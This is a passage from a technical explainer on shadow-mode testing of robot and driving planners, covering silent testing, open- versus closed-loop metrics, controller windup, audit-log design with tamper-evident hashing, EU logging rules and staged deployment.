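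Resetting the planner at every step also hides the steering errors that build up in closed loop. If the planner always steers one degree too far to the left, the log shows only a one-degree disagreement. If the planner were driving at 1.2 metres per second and never corrected the error, the robot would be about 42 centimetres off course after 20 seconds. A good planner would notice the drift and steer back, but the log can't show whether this one would.

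When the two commands agree, the recorded outcome applies to the planner, at least until they diverge. These moments are mostly easy, such as driving along an empty aisle, so a team that counts only them will overrate the planner.

### Letting a virtual robot continue

Engineers can see where the planner's errors lead by letting its commands move a virtual robot. Researchers at Darmstadt developed this idea for cars as Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), the method behind the term "silent testing". Weber and colleagues credit the concept to Wachenfeld and Winner. Wang developed and implemented it in his thesis. A human or an earlier automated system drives the real car. Software cut off from the actuators makes its own decisions from the real sensor data, and those decisions move a virtual car through a virtual copy of the surroundings.

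As soon as the two cars separate, the sensor data no longer fit the virtual one. Wang's method therefore transforms the coordinates of the detected objects. For a flat floor, the standard transformation is

p′ = R(−θ)(p − d)

where p is an object's position as seen from the real machine, d is the virtual machine's position relative to the real one, and θ is the difference in their headings. R(−θ) rotates the result into the virtual machine's frame. In the warehouse, if a pallet is 3 metres ahead of the real robot and the virtual robot is 2 metres ahead, the pallet is 1 metre from the virtual robot. If the virtual robot also points 10 degrees further left, the pallet appears 0.98 metres ahead and 0.17 metres to the right.

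The transformation moves objects that the real sensors have detected, but it can't add any they missed. A virtual robot 2 metres further on might see round the end of a rack that blocks the real robot's view. The method also needs a list of objects. A planner that works directly from camera images, like the one in the warehouse, would need new images from the virtual position, which a change of coordinates doesn't produce.

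The virtual surroundings become less reliable as the two machines move apart. Wang limits the problem with two settings. The lifetime is how long a virtual car runs before the software ends it, and the birth cycle controls how often a new one starts. With a lifetime of five seconds and a new virtual robot every second, the warehouse computer would run five at a time. At a speed difference of 0.4 metres per second, none would get more than 2 metres from the real robot. A short lifetime keeps the surroundings realistic but cuts off mistakes that develop slowly. The 42-centimetre drift took 20 seconds, so a virtual robot that ran for five seconds would show only about 10 centimetres of it.

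Software also has to find the few interesting moments in hours of driving. In VAAFO, triggers pick out possible critical scenarios, and a criticality index measures how dangerous the situation is. A simple index for the warehouse would be the braking a robot needs to avoid an obstacle divided by the braking available. The virtual robot, moving at 1.2 metres per second with the pallet 1 metre away, needs 0.72 metres per second squared, or 45 per cent of the 1.6 its brakes can provide. The real robot needs only 7 per cent. A trigger set at 40 per cent would fire for the virtual robot, and the software would save the data from the surrounding seconds, which it holds in a buffer. Braking alone is a crude measure for a car, which may also be able to steer away. *Verification and validation* proposes a measure based on acceleration that accounts for several kinds of evasive manoeuvre.

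In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) applied the method to two simulated cases and one real-world case. They conclude that it can assess an automated car's safety during the drive and that its triggers can find critical scenarios. Three cases illustrate the method but are too few to show how often the triggers miss a dangerous scene or fire for a harmless one.

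In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) first tested only part of a driving system, a program that detects lane markings, using images designed to mislead it. Their measures identified cases the program handled badly. They then ran field experiments in which pedestrians crossed a road under more and less dangerous conditions. Several virtual cars ran in parallel from different starting states.

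The extra virtual cars were most useful for finding scenarios prone to false-positive objects, which the software reports although nothing is there. A false pedestrian may hardly affect a virtual car that starts slowly or far away, while a car that starts faster and closer has to brake hard. Starting virtual cars from several states therefore lets engineers find more of the consequences of a single perception error. It doesn't show how a real pedestrian would have reacted to a virtual car, because the people crossing the road could see only the real one.

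That limitation also causes false alarms. Suppose a forklift follows 2 metres behind the operator's robot at the same speed, and the virtual robot slows to 0.4 metres per second. After five seconds the virtual robot is 2 metres behind the real one, where the recorded forklift is, and the software registers a collision. A real forklift driver would have slowed down. Weber and colleagues point out that VAAFO can wrongly rate a car's behaviour as dangerous even when the car's perception is consistent, and that someone then has to exclude those scenarios by hand. They suggest modelling how other road users behave to avoid this.

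### Replaying the moment with people who react

Adding those models turns the recording into a simulation. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, has moved in this direction across versions. In the first version, as *S2Planner* (2026) explains, the planner proposes one path, and a separate controller steers a simulated car along it for four seconds. The other vehicles follow their recorded motion whatever the simulated car does, and the planner cannot revise its path.

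According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), the second version adds a stage that tests the planner from other positions the car might plausibly have reached. Software renders the camera views for these positions from a 3D reconstruction of the scene, providing new images that VAAFO's change of coordinates can't. The surrounding traffic reacts using the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. In a fully closed-loop benchmark such as Bench2Drive, the planner drives whole routes.

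Engineers can also use a learned world model, a program trained to predict what the sensors will show after a given command. It needs no hand-written rules for how people move, but it has learned only from the kind of driving in its training data. If operators pass workers at 0.8 metres per second in every recording from the warehouse, the model's prediction for 1.2 metres per second is partly a guess, though the video it produces may still look convincing. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that simulators built from generated or reconstructed scenes still have visual artefacts and lack some of the annotations needed to score a planner.

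Before trusting such a simulator, engineers can replay the operator's command in it and compare the result with the recording. Any difference is the simulator's error. If the simulated robot stops half a metre from where the real one did, a result that depends on 20 centimetres is unreliable. This check doesn't work for the planner's command, because the robot never executed it and there is no recording to compare. The team can instead vary the worker's reaction, simulating the planner's command with a worker who steps back, one who freezes and one who keeps walking. If the robot avoids all three, the conclusion doesn't depend much on how people react. If it hits the one who keeps walking, the team can test that case on a track with a dummy.

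### Controllers with memory

Some controllers compute each command partly from what happened before, and shadow execution can corrupt that memory. The standard example is an integral term, which adds up past errors so that a controller can overcome a steady resistance such as friction. Suppose the warehouse planner includes a speed controller with the formula

a = 0.8e + 0.1 ∫ e dt

where e is the target speed minus the actual speed and a is the proposed acceleration. The target is 1.2 metres per second, and the operator holds the robot at 0.8, so e stays at 0.4. At first the controller proposes 0.32 metres per second squared. If it were driving, the robot would speed up and the error would shrink. In shadow mode nothing happens, so the integral keeps growing. After 30 seconds it contributes another 1.2, and the controller proposes 1.52.

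Control engineers call this integral windup. It makes the log misleading, because a checker may reject a violent acceleration that the controller would never have proposed if it had been in charge. It also makes a later handover dangerous. If the controller took over after those 30 seconds, it would accelerate the robot nearly five times as hard as intended. The robot would keep accelerating after it reached the target of 1.2 metres per second, because the integral falls only while the speed is above the target.

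Engineers can freeze the integral term while the controller isn't in charge, or make it track the command that the machine executes. Tracking repeatedly corrects the integral term by a fraction of the difference between the executed and proposed commands. This prevents windup but distorts the comparison, because it pulls the proposed command towards the operator's. In the example, with a tracking time of one second and the operator holding a steady speed, the proposed acceleration settles at 0.04 metres per second squared instead of the original 0.32. The log then shows almost no disagreement between the planner and the operator. A team that wants both a fair comparison and a controller ready to take over can run two copies of the controller, one with tracking for the takeover and one without it for the comparison.

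Learned planners have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A network may take its own recent commands as input or carry an internal memory from one step to the next. If it receives the commands it proposed, its memory reflects a drive that never took place. The program that estimates the robot's position will also be wrong if it predicts movement from the proposed commands. At the planner's 1.2 metres per second, it predicts 12 centimetres of movement in a tenth of a second, while the robot moves 8. Both the planner and the position estimator should receive the executed command.

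How much this matters depends on the method of comparison. Resetting the planner completely at every step erases its memory, so engineers end up testing a controller that will never exist in service. Resetting only the position and speed keeps the memory but lets errors accumulate in it. A virtual robot avoids both faults because it responds to the planner's commands, so the errors shrink as they would in real driving. It still needs a sensible starting memory, so each new virtual robot should begin with a few seconds of real sensor data and executed commands.

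Before a handover, the software must resynchronise the controller with the real machine. It loads the current position, speed and executed command, deletes plans based on the imaginary drive, and sets the integral term so that the first proposed command equals the present one. In the example, the operator is holding a steady speed, so the executed acceleration is zero and the integral term must start at −0.32 to cancel the other term. The robot then speeds up gradually. Control engineers call this method bumpless transfer, and the bolting robot's hand controller uses the same principle. A final check compares the first few proposals with the commands in force and blocks the handover if they are too far apart.

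### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Driving researchers have often asked whether open-loop tests can replace closed-loop tests, which are much more expensive. Early results were discouraging. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving quality. In a 2023 planning competition, the method that ranked first in open loop did poorly in closed loop. Li and colleagues then used a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration to match the best open-loop results on a popular dataset. Cars mostly keep moving as they already are, so a program can predict the human driver's path fairly well without any information about the road.

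*NAVSIM* started from this failure. It keeps the recorded scenes but scores what would happen to the simulated car, not its distance from the human's path. Its first score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C)/12

NC is the score for not causing a collision, and DAC is the score for staying in the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the time left before a possible collision, and C comfort. A car that stays safe and comfortable but makes only 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 0.92, while a car that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

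This works much better than measuring distance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch found eight driving systems with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For displacement error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems. Applying the standard formula to the seven pairs of results in the paper gives about −0.14, but with so few systems neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

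One exception was a system called SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight on NAVSIM and came third overall, but came fifth in closed loop. Across all eight, progress predicted the closed-loop score better than collision avoidance did (0.83 against 0.45), partly because all the collision scores were close to perfect. The paper attributes SafeDrive's drop to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, since the paper also states that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately. The comparison covers only eight systems and uses results collected from different publications, so the evidence is inconclusive.

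*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the method behind NAVSIM's second version, which gives more weight to synthetic views near the places the car would probably have reached. The method's scores accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results (R² = 0.8), compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier open-loop method. This supports testing a planner from positions the human never reached, though the improvement is modest and the closed-loop results came from a simulator.

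Zhao and colleagues found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once the simulation ran longer than the few seconds each planned path covers. They attribute this partly to differences between the simulator's images and those used in training, which they could largely correct. The more fundamental cause, in their view, is that training rewards a planner for a good complete path, but in use the car follows only the start of each path before the planner computes a new one. The planner therefore learns little about how others will react or how its own errors will accumulate. Adjusting the planners while they drove improved closed-loop results by up to 22 per cent.

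A good average correlation also depends on the scoring software working properly. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested NAVSIM's second version with a program that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. The program should have come last, but with one documented combination of software versions, it scored higher than a replay of the human driver over 12,146 scenes.

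| What drove the simulated car | Score with the faulty calculation | Score with an independent calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Blind program, straight ahead | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Replay of the human driver | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive, a learned planner | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed, a planner that considers other traffic | 67.1 | 86.2 |

Wei and colleagues traced this to an unstable calculation of the car's speed, which threw the simulated car far off the road. In the human replay, the car typically deviated from the path by 7.2 kilometres in a four-second drive. NAVSIM also has a forgiveness rule, which doesn't penalise the planner for breaking a driving rule that the human broke in the same scene. This is reasonable when a human has to cross a line to get round a parked lorry. Here the faulty calculation made the human appear to break almost every driving rule, so the blind program was forgiven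 almost everything. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty part of the calculation put the blind program back in last place, with the forgiveness rule still on.

The audit shows how a shared error can make a bad planner look good, but it doesn't show that published NAVSIM rankings are wrong. When the audit team rescored one published result, newer software versions gave 41.74, matching the reported 41.7, while the faulty combination gave zero. A shadow trial can go wrong in the same way as the faulty scoring. Suppose a warehouse team ignores the planner's violations whenever the operator commits the same ones. If an outdated map puts a no-go zone in the middle of a busy aisle, the planner and the operator both violate it all day, and the team stops looking at the planner's behaviour there. A simple safeguard is to score a blind planner that always drives straight ahead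 at 0.8 metres per second. If the blind planner does well, the score isn't measuring what the team thinks it is.

Even a sound correlation of 0.90 has limited use for a team with one planner. It describes how well one test ranks different systems, and the best of eight may still be unsafe. Comparing versions of the same planner may be more useful. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues, Waymo researchers found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models as they added data and computing power, but it did not hold across different designs. A lower error in the shadow log is therefore better evidence of progress after more training than after a redesign.

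### When a shadow result matches closed loop

Shadow execution can answer narrower questions accurately. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, used it to set the stiffness of a robot arm. A learned policy sets the arm's target position, and a simpler controller pulls the arm toward it like a damped spring. If the spring is too stiff, the arm moves more forcefully than it did when humans demonstrated the task.

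The researchers ran the trained policy on recorded images from the demonstrations without carrying out any of its actions. A model of the arm estimated the effort and energy of the proposed movements, and the researchers compared these with limits set at the 90th percentile of the demonstrations. The largest scale for the actions that respects both limits is

s = min(1, 1/U, 1/√W)

where U is the policy's effort and W its energy, each divided by its limit. The stiffness is then multiplied by s², because the energy in a spring grows with the square of how far it is stretched. If the policy uses 1.44 times the permitted energy and stays within the effort limit, s is 0.83 and the stiffness falls to 69 per cent of its original value.

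They then repeated the calculation in closed loop, with the policy moving a simulated arm for five attempts at each task. The table shows the stiffness as a fraction of the original.

| Group of tasks | Stiffness from shadow mode | Stiffness from closed loop | Success with shadow value | Success with closed-loop value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.699 | 0.646 | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Object | 0.461 | 0.460 | 86.4% | 86.3% |
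| Spatial | 0.531 | 0.546 | 88.3% | 88.1% |

The shadow and closed-loop stiffness values differ by at most 0.053 in the paper's table, which the text rounds to 0.05. Which value was used hardly affected success, but retuning raised the overall success rate from 78.5 to 87.9 per cent. On a real arm, with ten attempts at each of four tasks, the shadow value raised the success rate of the same kind of policy from 50 to 73 per cent. Yang and colleagues didn't derive a closed-loop value on the real arm, so the evidence that the two methods agree comes only from simulation. Their "shadow mode" also used recordings rather than live sensor data.

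This task avoids most of the warehouse's difficulties. The researchers needed one number to summarise many short movements, so errors in individual proposals could largely cancel out. They didn't have to predict whether any particular movement would succeed. The policy had learned from the same demonstrations, which probably kept its movements close to the recorded ones. There were also no pedestrians or forklifts to react to the arm. A moderate error in the stiffness did little harm, as the Goal tasks show.

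A warehouse team could use the same approach to estimate how hard the planner usually brakes or how often it commands more speed than the motors can deliver. Whether the planner would have hit the worker at the 5.5-metre mark is a different kind of question, because it depends on a single moment and on what he would have done.

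## What the audit record contains and how it is protected

All these comparisons depend on what the robot's software saved at the time. If a record leaves out the braking limit the checker used, or the version of the planner, nobody can reliably reconstruct the missing detail months later. Engineers therefore have to decide before the trial which questions they will want to answer using the records.

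### One record, field by field

Take the rejected command from the first warehouse example. The table shows a possible record of that moment, with invented times and version numbers.

| Field | Entry for this command | What nobody can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and sequence number | Run 61, proposal 184,203 | Notice that a record is missing |
| Time and clock source | 14:07:31.240, robot clock, within 2 ms of the site's time server | Put events on the robot and at the operator's station in order |
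| Inputs | References to camera frame 552,609 and laser scan 276,304, with a hash of each | Run the planner or a better checker on the same moment |
| State estimate and uncertainty | Speed 0.50 m/s; clear floor 0.90 m, give or take 0.10 m | Tell a bad command from a bad measurement |
| Proposed command | 1.20 m/s, no turn | Judge the planner at all |
| Software and model versions | Planner 4.2, checker 1.9, map of 3 October | Assign a mistake to the version that made it |
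| Active limits | Delay 0.25 s, braking 1.6 m/s², margin 0.20 m | Recalculate the verdict |
| Verdict, reason and delay | Reject; needs 0.95 m, has 0.80 m; 9 ms after the proposal | See which rule failed, and whether the verdict came in time |
| Executed command and its source | 0.50 m/s, slight left turn; remote operator, station 2 | Compare the planner with the person who drove |
| Execution mark | Proposal not executed; motor interface confirms isolation | Be sure that the planner didn't move the robot |

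For each event, the software should store the time of day, the reading of a counter that only runs forwards, and the estimated difference between the robot's clock and the clock at the operator's station. The time of day can jump when a computer synchronises its clock with a server, and two events a tenth of a second apart may then be recorded in the wrong order. The counter preserves the order of events on the robot, but its readings can't be compared directly with times recorded at the operator's station. In the earlier example, the planner commanded a stop about 0.85 seconds before the operator did. An unnoticed difference of half a second between the two clocks would change that lead to 0.35 or 1.35 seconds.

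Camera images are too large to copy into every record, so the record contains a reference to each image and the image's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its data. The reference must point to the image as the planner received it, after any cropping or compression. If the planner has memory, the team also needs its saved internal state, or the preceding seconds of input from a known starting point, to reproduce the command.

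A record that contains only "reject" is of little use in a later review. *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit trail for a robot that performs sterility tests in medical laboratories. Each check returns a yes-or-no decision, a confidence value, an explanation and, if something failed, a recovery plan. A written explanation helps a person who reads one record, and including the numbers behind it (0.95 metres needed, 0.80 available) also lets an engineer recalculate thousands of verdicts.

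The laboratory system re-enacts the robot's movements in a simulated copy of the room and adds the results to the stored trace. The simulation might show, for instance, that the force at a bottle cap would have broken the needle. Such results are useful, but they are not measurements, so a record needs to keep them separate from sensor readings. Otherwise, a reviewer may mistake a prediction for an observation.

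Sometimes a check produces no real verdict because it crashes or runs out of time. *DAM Architecture Reference* (2026), which documents a safety layer between a learned policy and a robot's hardware, distinguishes these two faults from an anomaly in the robot or its surroundings. The software treats all three as rejections, which is safe for a gate that enforces its verdicts. In a shadow log, however, counting the checker's own crashes as rejections would make the planner look worse than it is.

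The same software shows why a record needs to mark explicitly whether a command was executed. In "monitor" mode, the software runs every check, then sends the policy's original command to the hardware even if a check rejected it. In "log_only" mode, it sends the command without running the checks. The result it returns for each cycle lists the proposal, the individual decisions and the delays, but has no field for the mode. An engineer who finds a rejection in that result may have to look up the configuration to learn whether the arm moved.

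The mark should come from a measurement at the motor interface, like the signal for the indicator light described earlier. It matters even when nothing looks wrong, because if the planner and the operator both command half a metre per second, only the source and the mark show who was driving.

### When a field is missing

If the software stores every executed command but saves a proposal only when the checker accepts it, the team can't calculate a rejection rate or find out whether the rejections were right. Nobody would notice if the checker refused every left turn near the loading bay. At ten proposals a second, the planner should produce 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If 2,000 are missing at the end of the shift, the checker may have rejected them, the planner may have crashed for a few minutes, or the disk may have been full.

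Leaving out the executed command can also mislead readers about what caused an accident. Suppose the robot hits a pallet and the log contains only the planner's proposal of 1.2 metres per second and the gate's rejection of it. A reader could easily conclude that the gate had failed and the planner had caused the collision, although the operator was driving and the planner had no connection to the wheels.

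The limits are easy to leave out of the record because they rarely change. But without the limits and the load, a reviewer can't tell whether a verdict was right. At 1.0 metre of clearance, accepting the planner's command is right with a normal load but wrong with the heavy load described earlier. The software can write the limits in full once and again whenever they change, and put a short reference to them in each of the ten records it writes per second.

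### Or's authorization event

The closest thing to a general template is the "authorization event" in the 2026 review by Or, who heads a company in this field. He writes it as

ξ = (o, a, s, C, e, ρ, f)

where o is the history of observations, a the proposed action, s the estimated state and C the set of active constraints. The evidence e covers such things as sensor health and uncertainty. The decision ρ is one of the five verdicts mentioned earlier, and f is the fallback or replacement action, if there is one. A longer version in the same review adds the times of proposal, decision and commitment, and an audit trace with software versions, identifiers for the constraints and reason codes. Or offers the event as a way to compare different safety layers, not as a software standard, and he hasn't tested it in an experiment.

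The warehouse record fits most of this template, but it lacks the command that another controller executed and the mark that the proposal didn't run. Or's planner drives the robot, so there is no second controller to record, and an "authorize" normally means that the action went ahead, which it doesn't in shadow mode.

The time of commitment also needs a new definition. Or defines it as the last moment at which a block could still have stopped the action, and counts a correct block after that as a failure. A shadow command never reaches that moment, so the team has to store the deadline that would have applied if the planner had been in charge, such as the start of the next control period, and compare the verdict's time with it.

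The evidence field lets an engineer find one kind of mistake without knowing what was really in the aisle. A silent failure, as Or defines it, occurs when the checker authorizes an action that was unacceptable in the true state or that the evidence was too weak to justify. An engineer needs an independent source, such as later video, to establish the first case, but only the record to establish the second. If the checker accepted a command based on a clearance reading two seconds old, the acceptance was unjustified even if the aisle was empty.

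### Storing everything, or only the seconds around a trigger

Ten records a second at 2 kB each come to 20 kB a second, or 72 MB an hour. An eight-hour shift produces 576 MB, and a 128 GB memory card could hold more than 200 shifts. Four cameras, each recording compressed video at 4 megabits a second, together produce 7.2 GB an hour, a hundred times as much as the records.

Many systems therefore keep video in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. When a trigger fires, the software copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps saving for a set time, so the clip includes the seconds before the event. *DAM Architecture Reference* describes such a buffer for violations of its safety rules, but gives its length as a rolling 30 seconds in one place and as 30 seconds on either side in another, which would be twice as long. On the warehouse robot, a minute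 of video and records takes about 121 MB. With 20 triggers in a shift, the team stores 2.4 GB instead of 58 GB.

The buffer has to be long enough to include the cause of a problem. A 30-second buffer can capture a steering drift that builds up over 20 seconds, but not the loading of an outdated map that morning. A buffer in ordinary memory is also lost if a collision cuts the power, so the software has to save the clip quickly or keep the buffer in storage that survives a power loss.

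Triggers also bias what the team sees. Suppose a rejection is the only trigger, and in one month the checker rejects 300 commands and wrongly accepts 100 dangerous ones. The archive then holds clips of the 300 rejections but none of the 100 misses. Engineers can use the clips to work out how many rejections were justified, but not to find the dangerous commands that the checker accepted. A trigger on a criticality index, like the one in silent testing, has the same weakness if the index is computed from the map or sensor reading that caused the checker's mistake.

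You can't calculate a rate from triggered clips either, because they leave out the uneventful hours. A drop from forty clips one week to twenty the next might mean that the planner improved, that the robot drove half as far, or that someone raised the trigger threshold.

A reasonable compromise is to store the small records continuously, along with video around triggers and some video from random times. One ten-second clip at a random time in every ten minutes gives 48 clips a shift and takes less than 1 GB. If a fault affects 5 per cent of the driving time, at least one clip will probably show it. The chance is about 91 per cent if the fault is spread evenly through the shift. The clips will usually miss a fault that lasts only a few seconds, so they help more with common errors than with rare ones.

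### Showing that nobody changed the log

Suppose the robot later injures someone, and an employee changes the planner's speed in proposal 184,203 from 1.2 to 0.9 metres per second. At the lower speed the robot would have needed only 0.68 metres, so the altered record makes the proposal look safe and the checker faulty. An ordinary file might not show that anyone had changed it.

The usual protection starts with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a fingerprint of 256 bits. Changing one digit of the record gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same one. In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint together:

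hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the n-th record, H is the hash function and hₙ is the new fingerprint. If the employee edits one record, its fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting that fingerprint breaks the link to the next record. But anyone who can write to the log can also recompute all the later fingerprints, which takes an ordinary laptop seconds for a shift's 576 MB log.

Digital signatures make the log harder to forge. The robot signs each fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An employee who alters an entry can't forge the later ones without the private key. Engineers can put the key in a chip that never releases it, though the chip will sign whatever the robot's software sends. A 32-byte fingerprint and a 64-byte signature add about 5 per cent to a 2 kB record.

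The company that runs the robot controls the key, so it could still produce a new chain with valid signatures. External anchoring limits this risk. Once a minute, the software builds a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints of the last 600 records in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one value is left. The robot sends this final value and the number of records to an outside party, which publishes the value or stores it with the time. A later change to any of the 600 records would produce a different value. The company can also prove to an investigator that a record belongs to the tree by showing that record and about ten intermediate fingerprints, without handing over the other 599 records.

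An anchor can reveal that someone altered or cut off the log, but it can't restore the original. That requires a separate copy, preferably held by an organisation that can't write to the robot and gains nothing from a particular result. With an anchor every minute, the company still has up to a minute to rewrite records unnoticed, so it makes sense to send an anchor immediately after a collision.

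The VeritasChain Standards Organization combines hash chains, signatures, Merkle trees and public append-only logs in an open scheme for AI decisions. In a press release, it announced versions for trading systems and generated content and listed one for autonomous vehicles as planned. Its founder says in the release that people affected by an AI decision need "mathematical proof" instead of logs they have to trust. However, even if all the checks succeed, they prove only that the records have not changed since the anchor left the robot.

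Records may be false before they are signed. If a frozen camera attaches new times to an old image, the robot will sign a record with the wrong clearance. The records may also be incomplete, since a program that never logs rejections still produces an unbroken chain of acceptances. Sequence numbers reveal lost records as gaps if the planner's interface assigns them before the logger receives the proposal. Comparing the log with a second source helps more. For example, if the log shows the robot moving at half a metre per second for ten seconds, it should have travelled 5 metres. If the wheel sensors, which write to a separate recorder, measured 12 metres, at least one of the two records is wrong.

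### Logging duties and standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and major system changes, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and letting the organisation that uses it supervise its operation.

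The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, and the VeritasChain Standards Organization's press release still gives that date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

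Article 12 doesn't mention commands that were proposed but not executed. As VDE explains, it prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the matching input and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, whether an event has to be logged depends on whether it helps to identify a risk. Repeated rejections could well qualify if the planner and checker are part of a product on the market. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to a prototype in shadow mode. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which probably includes testing in a working warehouse.

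Two standards are meant to fill in the details. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and the catalogue entry still listed it as a final draft in September. The European one, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, builds on it and went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, on 28 May 2026. It is not yet a harmonised standard, so companies that follow it can't yet presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards that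 support the Act.

According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft of the international standard calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The log contents include error codes, severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. The summary doesn't cover proposed commands that engineers withheld on purpose. Logging these shadow commands as failed operations would be misleading. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, however, so a team can add the executed command and the execution mark.

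The AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder for events such as the system being switched on or off, asking the driver to take over or starting a minimal risk manoeuvre. Investigators can use the recording to establish whether the driver or the system was in charge. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires more data from driverless vehicles, including position, speed, software status, network delay and commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The data must be stored on particular occasions, including accidents, near-accidents and interventions by the technical supervisor. Neither list includes the proposals of a second planner with no access to the controls.

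California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which in effect means keeping a ring buffer. The data must be saved in read-only form and remain available for three years. The rule applies only to collisions in autonomous mode, so it doesn't cover collisions that happen while a person is driving and the software only runs in shadow. A company that wants to know what its shadow software proposed before a crash has to arrange the recording itself.

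### Operators, bystanders and deletion

The record used to compare the planner with the operator also shows how the operator works, including how quickly she braked, how often she came close to a rack and when she took a break. Her employer could use data from a safety trial to rank its staff, and an operator who expects this may drive more cautiously than usual, which would distort the comparison. In Germany, a works council has a say in the introduction of equipment that can monitor employees' performance. A team can replace names with codes and store the list that links them elsewhere, but anyone with the shift rota and the times in the log can usually work out who was driving.

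Recorded video can show workers crossing the aisle, or pedestrians on a public road, who never agreed to take part. Blurring their faces protects their privacy, but the planner received the sharp image and may propose a different command if engineers later run it on the blurred one. One solution is to keep the original clip for a short time, with access limited to a few named engineers, and keep a blurred copy for longer.

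The organisation also needs written rules for access to the logs. In the draft that VDE describes, logs may contain user identities only where privacy permits, and the organisation must decide who can read, write or delete the logs. An outside party may receive logs only if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store them securely and delete them once it no longer needs them. These conditions also apply to whoever holds the separate copy.

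How long to keep the records depends on their purpose. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, while EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires. Germany's Road Traffic Act covers cars that switch between driver and automated control, and requires their stored position and time data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident. None of these rules sets a specific period for shadow records. A warehouse team might delete unblurred video after 30 days, except for clips needed in an investigation, and keep the small records until the trial has ended and someone has reviewed the results.

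The team can delete a video clip without changing the log if the chain contains only the clip's fingerprint (its hash). Another method, which VeritasChain Standards Organization calls crypto-shredding, is to encrypt each clip with its own key and destroy the key. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup. Short entries need more care because their fingerprints can reveal them. If the log contains the hash of an operator's staff number and there are 40 operators, anyone can hash all 40 numbers and find the match. Adding a long random value to each number before hashing prevents this, provided that the team stores the random values separately and deletes them along with the names.

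## Using the records to decide whether a system may take control

After some months of shadow execution, the warehouse team must decide whether to let the planner take control. Teams usually increase a new controller's influence gradually, and each increase should depend on evidence they could collect under the previous arrangement.

### The usual sequence

| Step | Who moves the robot | Evidence needed before the next step |
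|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody | The planner does well on recordings that played no part in its training, and clearly beats a blind program that drives straight ahead |
| Simulation | The planner, in a simulator | It copes with failed sensors and with people who react badly, in a simulator that reproduces recorded drives |
| Shadow execution | The operator | Enough clean encounters of every important type, with verdicts that arrived in time |
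| Advice | The operator, who sees the proposals | Operators turn down bad proposals and don't drive worse with the display on |
| Limited live control | The planner, behind an enforcing gate and at low speed | The gate steps in about as often as the shadow records predicted, and handing back control works |
| Wider use | The planner | Monitoring continues, and a new site or version sends the planner back some steps |

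*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, lists a similar sequence of six stages: development on old records, validation at other places and times, silent evaluation, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. The warehouse table has no randomised trial, but the team could run one during limited live control by choosing at random which shifts the planner controls, since it will otherwise tend to get the quiet ones.

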